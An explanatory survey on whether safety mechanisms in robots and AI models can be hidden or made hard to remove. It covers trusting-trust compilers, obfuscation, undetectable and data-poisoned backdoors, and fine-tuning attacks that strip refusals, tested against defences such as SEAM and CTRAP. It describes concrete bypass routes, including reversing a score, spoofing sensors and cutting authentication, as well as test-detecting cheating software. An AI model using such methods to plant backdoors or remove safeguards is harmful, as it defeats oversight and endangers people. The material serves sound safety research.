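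One design also does not represent all of them. The Ethical Layer reduces everything to a single number in one place, so there was bound to be a line of code that a builder could change. *Machine Ethics*, an overview of the field from around that time, counted only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, including this group's, so there were few other designs on which to try the experiment. A robot whose caution came from training would have no such line, because the caution would be spread over millions of weights, although a builder might be able to train it away.

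### Asking a server for permission

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest one technical defence in the 2016 paper. The robot would have to connect to a secure server and prove that its ethical rules were the approved ones. If it failed, it would stop working. In *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), a post on the robotics news site Robohub, Winfield adds that the server would send back a cryptographic "ethics ticket" that the robot needs to switch on its ethical functions.

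They thought this was feasible but unlikely to deter a determined hacker or an unethical designer. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) added encryption of the rules as a second defence in a revised conference version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, and pointed out that attackers might steal the keys to either. Bypassing the server may be easier. The program that requests the ticket runs on the robot, so a builder who can change the scoring line may also be able to make the robot start without a ticket. The builder could also submit an untouched copy of the approved rules to the server and run different ones.

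The two versions of the paper also differ on what should happen when authentication fails. In the 2016 version, failure disables the whole robot, so it cannot operate without approved rules unless someone removes the check. But a network outage might also stop a hospital robot in the middle of its round. In the 2018 version, failure disables only the ethical rules, and the robot carries on without them. This is a sensible precaution against the aggressive robot, since altered rules would never run, but it gives no protection against a builder who wants to be rid of the rules, because he can disable them by cutting the connection.

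In both versions, Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the problem is beyond the scope of engineering and requires laws and regulators. They reason that robots are tools, so humans are always responsible for how they behave. In the 2018 version, they add that no technical step would stop a dishonest manufacturer from building in unethical behaviour, and mention the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The company's diesel cars had software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution properly only during the test. Vanderelst and Winfield expect fear of a ruined reputation to discourage similar cheating with robots, and say that compliance with ethical standards would help. However, enforcing a law depends on somebody detecting the offence, and Volkswagen sold such cars for years before researchers measured their emissions on the road.

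In the 2016 post, Winfield thought that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks and that the answer was to make their ethics impossible to hack. By 2018, in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he was no longer sure. He and Vanderelst doubted the wisdom of putting ethical decision making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars at all, even with strong regulation. The experiments were the same in both versions, so the change came from a different judgement of the risk rather than from new results.

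They never tested the comparison behind that judgement. They grant that hackers can attack any robot, but argue that turning one without explicit ethics into a weapon is much harder, because explicit ethics concentrates a robot's behaviour in a few rules. This may be true of a simple machine, but it is less convincing for a driverless car, which has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid hitting them, and which typically chooses its path by giving collisions a very large penalty. An attacker could reverse that penalty much as Vanderelst and Winfield reversed the person's score. If so, leaving out the ethics would not remove the danger, which comes from combining predictions about people with a score that somebody can edit.

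In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), including Winfield, answer critics who had questioned the reasons for building artificial moral agents, but they disagree among themselves about where robots should use ethical reasoning. Adam Poulsen wants care robots to adapt to a patient's values, but only in situations that the designers have settled in advance. He would keep ethical reasoning out of surgical robots because it might interrupt the operation and good design can provide the safety. The lifting robot is closer to the surgical case. It needs to detect people and stop, but not to know what they want, so a builder has less to misuse.

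Susan and Michael Anderson want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on its "human designers and builders". This is usually reasonable, but the one-line change shows why a court might have to consider designers and builders separately. If a repairer adds the minus sign to a harmless robot, the robot becomes harmful, but almost all of it is still the designer's work. The court would have to decide whether the designer should have made the line harder to change.

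### Guardrails on newer robots

Many recent robots take instructions in ordinary language and rely on large trained models. Sinha and colleagues describe several kinds of guardrail for these robots. Some hand control to a person when the robot is in a situation it can't assess. Others work automatically. For instance, a learned model of the world can predict a hazard so that the robot steers away from it, or a language model can check a proposed action before the robot carries it out. These automatic guardrails work much like the Ethical Layer, but they use trained models instead of straight-line predictions and the distance formula.

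A builder can't reverse a model trained to judge safety just by adding a minus sign. But the model still has to be connected to the robot, and ordinary software has to turn a verdict of "unsafe" into a stop. A builder can delete or reverse that step without understanding the model. Some of these guardrails are also designed to stop people who can only talk to the robot and try to trick it with cleverly worded instructions, rather than builders, who can alter the robot itself.

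Sinha and colleagues report a difficulty similar to the one in the drug-selling example. Designers often split a robot's software into a high-level planner and low-level controllers, and a mismatch between them can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. This supports Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's case for checking the whole combination, although their proposed logic would be hard to apply to trained models. A guardrail for a robot that does many jobs must also recognise an equally broad range of dangers, which Sinha and colleagues regard as an open problem.

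They want safety built in at every stage, from the choice of training data to the hardware, rather than added after the robot is already capable. A builder would then gain less by deleting one safety layer, because some of the robot's caution would be in the same weights as its skills. They also ask whether designers could move safety from software into hardware, since attackers can get round software. Their suggestions include sensors that authenticate their own signals and parts that detect tampering, though they present these as possibilities for future robots.

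## What mathematics says about hiding a mechanism and about removing it

Vanderelst and Winfield knew which line of their robot's program to change, but a builder new to a program has to find the safety mechanism first. A designer might hope to hide it so well that the builder never finds it, even with the complete design.

Computer scientists have proved a good deal about this kind of hiding, usually for cases where an attacker conceals a harmful function and a defender looks for it. The theorems don't depend on whether the hidden function is harmful, so they also apply when a designer conceals a safety mechanism and a builder looks for it.

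### A compiler that puts back what the builder deleted

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into an executable, the file that the computer runs. Anyone who checks a program by reading its source code assumes that the compiler translates it faithfully. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed in three stages how to make a compiler violate that assumption without leaving any sign in the source code.

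He began with a program that prints its own source code. The program stores most of its text as data and prints that text twice, once as code and once as data. It can also carry and copy any amount of extra text.

The second stage is possible because many compilers are written in the language they translate. Thompson's example is the vertical tab, which is character number 11. A programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source code, compiles it and installs the result. He can then replace the 11 with the symbol for a vertical tab, because the installed compiler already translates that symbol as 11. The source code no longer contains the number, but each new compiler gets it from the one that compiled it.

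In the third stage, Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and mistranslated it, so that the program also accepted a password he had chosen. A second piece of code recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both additions. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted the additions from the source code. From then on, the compiler inserted both additions whenever it compiled its own clean source code, and inserted the backdoor whenever it compiled the clean source code of the login program.

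A designer could use the same trick to protect people. Suppose the designer of the crate-lifting robot supplies a compiler along with the controller's source code. If the factory deletes the check on the distance to the nearest person and recompiles, the compiler puts it back. The factory's engineers could read every line of the source code and wrongly conclude that the check was gone.

The trick takes little code. Thompson's original 1975 program consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) describes asking Thompson for the program and running it.

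It is also easy to break by accident. Thompson's code found the login program by looking for one exact line of text. If the factory rewrote the corresponding line of the controller to suit a new motor, the compiler would no longer recognise the program and would insert nothing. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, points out that whoever plants such a function can make it look for many patterns. But a pattern that matches the wrong program may cause strange behaviour and expose the scheme.

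Thompson once let another group at Bell Labs copy his altered compiler. According to Cox, the group noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a bug. They eventually broke the hidden code's ability to copy itself, which left them with a clean compiler. Thompson says they never found out what had been wrong with it, so they removed a hidden function without understanding it.

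### Checking with a second compiler

Thompson's moral was that nobody can trust code they did not entirely write themselves. Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested a way round this in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler developed it into a full method with a formal proof. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was made by compiling its own source code with itself. The check then has three steps:

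1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the final file with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The compiler from the first step will look nothing like the suspect one, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way. But both come from the same source code, so if the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in that code, the two should behave identically. They should produce the same output from the same input, and the files in the third step should match. If the suspect compiler contains a function that it secretly copies into its successors, the second compiler will not have inserted that function and the files will differ.

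The proof requires that the second compiler handle the same language and contain no hidden function that affects this job. The suspect compiler's source code must also describe a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is widely used in industry. One of the four was a small compiler that somebody had deliberately corrupted, and the method detected it.

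A match shows only that the source code and the executable correspond. Somebody still has to read the source code, which may not happen for years. Around 1994, a developer at the software company Borland put a hidden account into its InterBase database, with the user name "politically" and the password "correct". Borland released the source code to the public in July 2000, and outside programmers found the account within six months. Borland's staff had the source code all along, so having a complete design doesn't mean that anyone has studied it.

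A factory building the lifting robot could use the check to discover that the supplied compiler adds something, or could skip the check and build the controller with a different compiler. The hidden function protects people only while the factory keeps using the designer's tools.

Thompson expected such functions to be harder to find at lower levels, such as the code inside a processor, and the same seems to be true of the circuits themselves. Wheeler explains in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that comparing two chips is fundamentally harder than comparing two files, and that chip makers often have no legal right to know what is in the circuit blocks they buy. He cites researchers who built a malicious circuit that can be as small as a single gate, the basic switching element of a chip. He also mentions an X-ray method that may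 one day let people check a whole chip without damaging it.

### Making a program unreadable

A designer could also give the builder the real program in a form he can run but can't understand. This is called obfuscation. Programmers have many informal ways of doing it, such as using meaningless names and tangled instructions, but these only slow a reader down. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) whether any method could obfuscate programs perfectly.

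They defined a perfect obfuscator as a tool that turns any program into another with the same behaviour, without making it enormously longer or slower. The new program must also be a "virtual black box". This means that anything a person can efficiently work out from its code, he could also have worked out by feeding it inputs and watching the outputs. ("Efficiently" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

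Barak and colleagues proved that no such tool exists. In its simplest form, the proof uses a program with two functions and two long secret numbers, A and B. The first function returns B if its input is A, and zero otherwise. The second takes another program as input, runs it on A, and returns "yes" if the result is B.

Someone who has the code can feed the first function into the second and get a "yes", however thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled both. To get a "yes" by only trying inputs, they would have to write a program that turns A into B without knowing either number, and they couldn't even tell whether the first function ever returns anything but zero. So someone with the code can always learn a fact that they couldn't learn by trying inputs.

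Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the programs in their proof are contrived. Their theorem rules out a tool that can obfuscate every program, but it doesn't show that a builder can understand a given robot controller. They also left open whether some weaker kind of obfuscation is possible, and it turned out that one probably is.

The weaker kind is called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated program was made from. For example, the designer might write one version of the robot's controller with the distance check in a separate block, and another with the check mixed into the path planning. If both versions are the same size and behave identically, a builder who receives an obfuscated controller can't tell which version it came from.

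Many researchers proposed ways to do this, but each relied on new mathematical assumptions, and other researchers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction that relies only on problems people had already studied for other reasons. It needs four of these to be very hard:

- solving a large set of linear equations in which every result is slightly wrong
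- solving a similar set in which most results are exact and a few are completely random
- telling the output of a very simple random-number generator from true randomness, when each output bit depends on only a few input bits
- a version of the Diffie-Hellman problem, on which much ordinary encryption depends

Nobody has proved that any of the four is hard, but researchers have studied them for a long time without finding a fast solution. If someone found one, the proof would no longer support the construction.

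Even so, the guarantee is weaker than a designer wants, because it applies only to programs that behave identically, and a controller that stops for people doesn't behave like one that ignores them. The theory also limits the obfuscated program's running time only to some power of the original's, so the program could be far too slow for a controller that has a tenth of a second to react.

A more basic problem is that a builder could bypass the check without reading any of the code, even if perfect obfuscation were possible. Suppose the controller were a sealed box that took in scanner readings and sent out motor commands. A builder could put a cheap computer between the scanner and the box and have it report an empty floor. Because obfuscation preserves a program's behaviour, the controller would keep lifting crates, as it always does when the floor is empty. To prevent this, the designer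 would need a scanner that signs its readings with a secret key.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Trained models are hard to read even when nobody has obfuscated them, so they may seem a better place to hide something. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that they sometimes are.

Their example is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has planted a backdoor. For a fee, it secretly tells applicants how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount they want to borrow, so that the model approves the loan.

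The meaning of "undetectable" here depends on the bank's access to the model. In *black-box* testing, the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. In *white-box* testing, it also has the complete model, including all the weights.

The black-box version uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The firm adds a part to the model that looks for a valid signature in the minor details of each application and changes the answer if it finds one. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. An outsider who has seen some doctored applications still can't produce a new one. This method works on any model if the signature scheme is secure. But it hides the backdoor only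 from people who test the model's behaviour, and someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues have proofs for white-box testing of two simple kinds of model. Both use a layer of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The dishonest firm follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only when it picks the random numbers. It draws them from a distribution that has a hidden pattern but that no efficient test can distinguish from the honest one. The bank can inspect every weight and all the training data and still not know whether there is a backdoor.

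One of these proofs assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, which is like a group of people who all know one another hidden in a huge and otherwise random network of acquaintances. Neither proof covers the large models that control modern robots, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular training methods as an open question.

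They also asked whether the bank could remove a backdoor by training the model a little further. They showed that the signature version can survive this training, which is encouraging for a designer because many builders will fine-tune a robot's model anyway. They had not settled whether the white-box backdoors can be made to survive too.

All of these backdoors must be triggered extremely rarely in ordinary use. If doctored applications turned up regularly among the bank's normal ones, the bank would notice that the altered model gave different answers. A safety mechanism can't always meet this condition.

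### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A builder who can't find a hidden function may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

They illustrate the idea with a faulty adding program. It adds and subtracts whole numbers from 0 to n − 1 and starts again from 0 when it passes the end, like a clock. It gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random, and nobody knows which ones. Suppose n is 100 and you want to add 20 and 30. Because 20 + 30 might be one of the bad inputs, you instead pick a random number, say 57, and ask for 20 + 57, which is 77. Then you ask for 30 − 57, which is 73 on this clock, and add the two results by asking for 77 + 73, which is 50.

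Each of the three answers has an 85 per cent chance of being correct, so all three are correct about 61 per cent of the time. If you repeat the procedure 101 times with new random numbers and take the majority answer, that answer will be right at least 99 per cent of the time. Someone who had sabotaged the sum 20 + 30 would gain nothing, because you would hardly ever ask for it.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to trained models, with conditions on the task rather than on the model. The model must be accurate on average, and the correct answers must follow a fairly simple pattern. In one result, the correct answers are yes or no and are close to a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes short decision trees and rules that depend on only a few features of the input. The method produces an entire clean model. In other results, the correct answers are numbers close to a linear or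 polynomial formula, and the method cleans one answer at a time, which takes less computing. None of these methods requires access to the weights.

The lifting robot's minimum distance might qualify, because it is close to a polynomial in the speeds and reaction times, but deciding whether a camera image contains a person almost certainly doesn't qualify. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

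This kind of cleaning could remove a safety mechanism along with any malicious backdoor if the mechanism is a hidden exception that changes the model's answers only in rare cases. If stopping for people is instead part of the correct answer in everyday situations, the cleaned model should still usually stop, because the method preserves average accuracy. A designer would therefore do better to make the safe behaviour part of the robot's ordinary task than to hide it.

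### Backdoors planted through training data

In practice, most people who plant a backdoor in a language model do it by adding examples to the training data that pair inputs containing a secret trigger with the response they want. A designer could try to add a hidden protective behaviour in the same way. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko argues that this method can't give the protection of a digital signature, where only the holder of the key can produce triggers.

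If an attacker can train a model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training procedure to learn the trigger rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will also fail.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret value for its position, the products were added, and whether the list was a trigger depended on the remainder after dividing the total by 1,024. The attacker and the defender received the same number of examples. The table gives the range of results across the four models when the attacker's training data contained 10,000 triggers.

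| Secret rule | Attacker's model on new inputs | Defender's reconstruction on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% correct | 85–93% correct |
| Secret multipliers for all positions | 50–51% correct | 48–51% correct |

Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. With the hard rule, the attacker's models were still 82 to 87 per cent correct on the examples they had trained on, so they had memorised many of them without learning a rule that worked on new ones. The attacker had kept the easy rule just as secret as the hard one, but the secrecy did not protect it.

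The result doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights or planted through the random numbers used in training. Kaneko points to earlier work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. The result is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. Finally, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which may be very hard to get if the attacker has made triggers rare.

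Examples of a safety mechanism working are usually easy to get. A builder can make the lifting robot stop by walking in front of it.

### Why a working safety mechanism reveals itself

None of these papers is about safety mechanisms, so the rest of this argument is an inference from their definitions, and no one has proved it. A backdoor can stay hidden because it responds only to a secret signal, but a safety mechanism has to respond to ordinary dangers. If the lifting robot stops for anyone who comes too close, a builder can discover this by coming too close. The mechanism therefore doesn't meet the definition of undetectability, because robots with and without it behave differently on inputs that anyone can produce.

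The difference shows up even if the builder only watches. Suppose, as an invented example, that a certain hazard makes the robot stop once in 1,000 hours of work on average, and the builder tests it for 3,000 hours. If the hazard occurs at random and at a steady rate, the probability of at least one stop is

1 − e^(−3000/1000) = 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 0.95

So he has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mechanism act. The test would take 125 days of continuous running with one robot, or less than two weeks with ten. If he can guess the hazard, he can stage it in an afternoon.

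By contrast, suppose only one number, 128 binary digits long, triggers a backdoor. A builder who tried a million numbers a second would need about 10^25 years to try them all.

A builder who sees the robot stop learns that a mechanism exists and roughly when it acts, but not where it is. Obfuscation or a very intricate design might hide the location. But he may not need to find it, because he can feed the controller false readings or replace the whole program. With a trained model, he can use recorded stops as examples to train the behaviour away, although it can be hard to remove learned behaviour completely.

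Some safety mechanisms act very rarely, such as those that take over only after two other safeguards have failed. If a mechanism acts once in 100,000 hours, a builder would need 300,000 hours of testing, or 34 years with a single robot, for the same 95 per cent chance of seeing it act, so it could go unnoticed for a long time. But a warehouse owner who wants to know whether the mechanism works would need just as much testing. Any design that hides a mechanism from the builder's tests also hides it from the owner's, unless the designer tells her which conditions to stage, and then the builder can find out too.

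A remote emergency stop is an exception, because it waits for a secret signal. The designer could hide a function that halts the robot when it receives a message signed with her key. A builder who only tested the robot's behaviour would have practically no chance of triggering it. If each signature covered the date and the robot's serial number, he couldn't reuse an old message either. The designer could also show an inspector that the function was still there by sending a valid message.

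But a remote stop protects people only if somebody notices the danger and sends the signal in time, so it doesn't help a worker who steps in front of a moving arm. The first use also reveals that the stop exists. Even a builder who only suspects that it exists can disconnect the robot's radio without finding the code.

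## Tests of AI models meant to fail when their safeguards are removed

A builder who has a robot's trained model can retrain it without understanding how it works. If he wants the crate-lifting robot to stop less often, he can train the model to keep the arm moving when somebody stands nearby. The designer could try to prepare the model so that this training also ruins its ability to lift crates. If that worked, stopping for people would be structurally essential, like the First Law in "Robbie".

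Researchers have built language models meant to fail when their safeguards are removed, and have attacked them to see whether they do. There seem to be no such tests from 2025 or 2026 on the models that control robots.

### Robots that learn hazardous tasks from safe ones

The closest robot experiment is in *HazardArena* (2026). The researchers used a model called π0 to control a Franka Panda, a robot arm common in laboratories. They fine-tuned the model on safe tasks only, then gave it similar but hazardous instructions, such as mixing cleaning products. The arm completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the hazardous ones. When the researchers added examples of refusals to the training data, the arm completed 47.4 per cent of the safe tasks and 0.4 per cent of the hazardous ones.

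The 39.6 per cent figure probably understates the danger, since the arm sometimes began a hazardous task and failed only because it lost its grip. The experiment shows that a designer can add refusals easily, but it did not test whether they would survive further training by a builder. They may not, because safe and hazardous tasks use much the same movements, so an arm that refuses the hazardous ones probably still has the skill to do them.

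### How language models lose their safety training

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Further training can accidentally undo this. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers gave four versions of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, a new kind of safety training and then fine-tuned them on 400 harmless conversations. All four lost the safety they had gained. One version's score for helping with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and another's rose from 0.08 to 0.91. Meta's own safety-trained version stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning, so fine-tuning doesn't always cause this loss.

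The new safety training could make a model resist a different attack, an automated method for removing refusals. So a safeguard that withstands a deliberate attempt to remove it can still disappear when a builder makes an ordinary adjustment.

Deliberate attacks are more effective. *TamperBench* (2026) covers 21 open-weight models, some with extra defences. For each model, the researchers looked for the attack that made it most harmful while leaving most of its ability intact. After that attack, every model scored above 0.74 on the same scale.

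The researchers also tried attacks that made no attempt to preserve the model's abilities. One cut Qwen3-8B's score on a general-knowledge test from 59 per cent to 18 per cent, even though that model had no self-destruct trap. Because a careless attack can badly damage an ordinary model too, a trap has to be judged by how it holds up against attackers who try to keep the model's abilities intact.

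### SEAM: harmful training that damages everything else

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a method called SEAM that makes harmful and harmless learning work against each other. During training, a computer calculates how the model's error would change if each weight rose slightly. The list of these numbers is called the gradient. The computer then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

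Let g_a be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for harmless ones. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the error on harmful examples, the error on harmless examples changes by about

−η (g_a · g_b)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. For example, take a model with only two weights and let g_a be (1, 0). In an ordinary model, g_b might be (0.8, 0.6). A step of size 0.1 towards harm then lowers the harmless error by 0.08, so the attacker improves the model's general ability as he goes. If the designer can arrange for g_b to be (−0.8, 0.6) instead, the same step raises the harmless error by 0.08.

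SEAM tries to arrange this by minimising the sum

L(θ) = L_ul(θ) + α L_up(θ) + β L_sd(θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and α and β set the balance between the terms (Wang and colleagues used 1 and 0.01). The terms are:

- L_sd, the self-destruct term, is the cosine similarity of g_a and g_b. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
- L_ul, the unlearning term, is the error on harmful answers with a minus sign. Minimising it makes the model worse at giving such answers, so an attacker has to take more steps, and each step does more damage.
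- L_up, the utility term, is the error on refusing harmful requests.

Minimising L_sd exactly would take far too much computing for a large model, so Wang and colleagues estimate the update direction by comparing gradients at slightly different weights. When they left out L_sd, attacks hardly affected general ability, which is good evidence that this term causes the collapse. The model trained without L_up performed little better than chance even before any attack.

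The tests of SEAM covered five models with between 3 and 8 billion weights, though most of the reported results are for Llama 2 7B. SEAM reduced that model's performance in normal use only slightly, with its average on four tests of general ability falling from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent. After fine-tuning on harmless tasks, the model with SEAM scored 89.7 per cent at sorting news articles by topic, against 90.0 for the original model, and 17.3 per cent on school mathematics, against 18.8.

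Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harmful request and attacked it with seven others to see whether the trap works for kinds of harm that the designer did not foresee. In the table, harmfulness is a classifier's average rating of the model's answers, and ability is the model's average score on the same four tests.

| Attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
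|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Weakest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Second weakest | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| Middle | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Second strongest | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The strong attacks turned the undefended model into a capable and harmful one, but left the SEAM model scoring close to chance on some of the tests, as the designer would want.

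The weakest attack on SEAM gave a worrying result. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 per cent and its ability above 30. They report that no attack in their main set compromised the model protected by SEAM, but their table shows that the weakest one did, with harmfulness at 11.7 per cent and ability at 49.7. The model also came close to being compromised in another test, in which they hid harmful examples among harmless ones. At the highest proportion of harmful examples they tried, harmfulness reached 9.5 per cent and ability stayed at 50.8. SEAM still helped a great deal, since the undefended model reached 76.6 per cent harmfulness, but the protected model did not self-destruct.

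Wang and colleagues also report that SEAM withstood several attacks adapted to it. They leave for later work attacks that pursue one harmful task while preserving the model's abilities. A builder who wanted a robot to lift crates but ignore people would want to use this kind of attack.

### CTRAP: a model that can only say "error"

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, choose in advance how the model will fail. After enough harmful training, it should repeat the word "error" whatever anyone asks it. They train the model to minimise

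ℓ(θ; safe examples) + λ C(θ − α g_a)

The first part is the error on ordinary safety training, which includes both refusals and helpful answers. C measures how far the model is from collapse. It is the average of −log p over ordinary conversations, where p is the probability that the next word is "error". C is about 0.01 if p is 0.99 and about 6.9 if p is 0.001.

The trap works because C is measured at θ − α g_a, the weights that the model would have after one step of harmful training. The designer therefore looks for weights that behave normally as they are, but that a harmful step would push towards "error". Both λ and α were 0.1 in the main experiments.

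Yi and colleagues assume a weaker attacker than Wang and colleagues do. Their attacker is a customer who sends examples to a company, which fine-tunes the model on its own computers. The customer can't access the weights or choose how fast the model learns. This assumption fits a robot whose model stays on the designer's server, but not one built by a factory that has the whole model.

The tests covered three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, gave harmful answers after training on different numbers of harmful examples.

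| Harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 22.6% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 43.8% | 2.5% |
| 400 | 58.2% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 11.3% |

CTRAP did much better throughout, but its figure was rising when the tests stopped at 500 examples, and it's hard to say where it would have levelled off. Results also varied between models, averaging 1.5 per cent over these five attacks for Qwen2 7B and 10.4 per cent for Llama 2 7B.

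The trap had little effect on normal use. Averaged over the three models, accuracy after harmless fine-tuning went from 93.0 to 93.7 per cent at judging whether a text was positive or negative, went from 85.6 to 84.9 per cent at sorting news, and stayed at 40.7 per cent on school mathematics. But the designer has to choose the settings λ and α carefully, because making either one ten times larger or smaller raised the rate of harmful answers to between 6.0 and 12.2 per cent.

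Yi and colleagues report that C rises sharply when the trap goes off, but by their formula it should fall, because a model that outputs only "error" has a C near zero. They may have plotted something other than C. The trap did go off in the example they print, where a model given harmful training responds to a question about swear words by beginning a sentence and then repeating "error" dozens of times.

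### Putting such a trap in a robot

SEAM doesn't control what a model does after it collapses. A collapsed language model prints nonsense, but a robot's model sends commands to motors, so a lifting robot might swing its arm at random. CTRAP's approach looks safer here because the designer could choose "hold still" as the fixed output instead of "error", though neither method seems to have been tried on a robot.

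It may also be harder to separate harmful learning from harmless learning in a robot. Wang and colleagues found that the gradients from the two overlapped in an ordinary language model and that SEAM separated them. For the lifting robot, the harmful lesson is to move a crate to the shelf while somebody is standing there, which is the same as its everyday work except for the person. A trap set off by the harmful lesson might therefore also go off when an honest builder teaches the robot to handle a new crate.

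The figures for SEAM and CTRAP come from their designers, who also chose the attacks, and a builder may think of others. An inspector could add to this evidence fairly easily, because anyone can copy a model exactly. She could attack a copy without changing the robot's own model, then check that the file in each robot matches the file she copied.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data so that an attacker would have no such knowledge to bring back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents.

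Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, rate filtering dangerous material out of training data among the most durable defences. They wrote the framework at Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models. They say models that never saw the dangerous material resist harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers patched afterwards, and do just as well on unrelated tasks. But someone can still give a filtered model the missing information later, for example in a document.

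Filtering would probably do little for the lifting robot. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and that it does not make simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, any more durable. Stopping for people is such a tendency. A robot needs no special knowledge to hit somebody, only the ability to move its arm, which the designer can't leave out.

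### A challenge to the filtering result

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, ask whether removing information from a model can guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to put it back. They measure information as mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing tells you about another, and is zero if the two are unrelated. If a filter removes every harmful document from the training data, the finished weights have zero mutual information with those documents.

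They prove that removing a model's information about a task doesn't guarantee that the model will be hard to retrain, because its structure may still let it learn the task quickly. Their simplest counterexample has a single weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model answers a times x. The designer releases the model with a set to 0, so it always answers 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer. Its error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, which makes every answer correct.

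The second part of the proof concerns models that behave identically but learn at different speeds. A model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same answers as one that multiplies by 6 and then by 1. But adding 0.1 to the first number raises the product by 0.3 in the first model and by 0.1 in the second. The same training step can therefore change one model more than the other, although they contain the same information. Any guarantee based only on the information in a model has to hold for the version that learns fastest.

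Rosati and colleagues then tested the actual *Deep Ignorance* models, which have 6.9 billion weights. They rewrote one model with filtering and one without, each in a form that gave the same answers but learned at a different speed. They trained the two originals and the two rewritten versions for 293 updates on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gets 25 per cent right, and repeated each run three times.

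| Version | Correct on questions used in training | Correct on new questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slower form | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, faster form | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The slower form of the unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous material, yet it looked more resistant than the filtered model. So a tester who sees a model relearn slowly can't conclude that the knowledge is missing.

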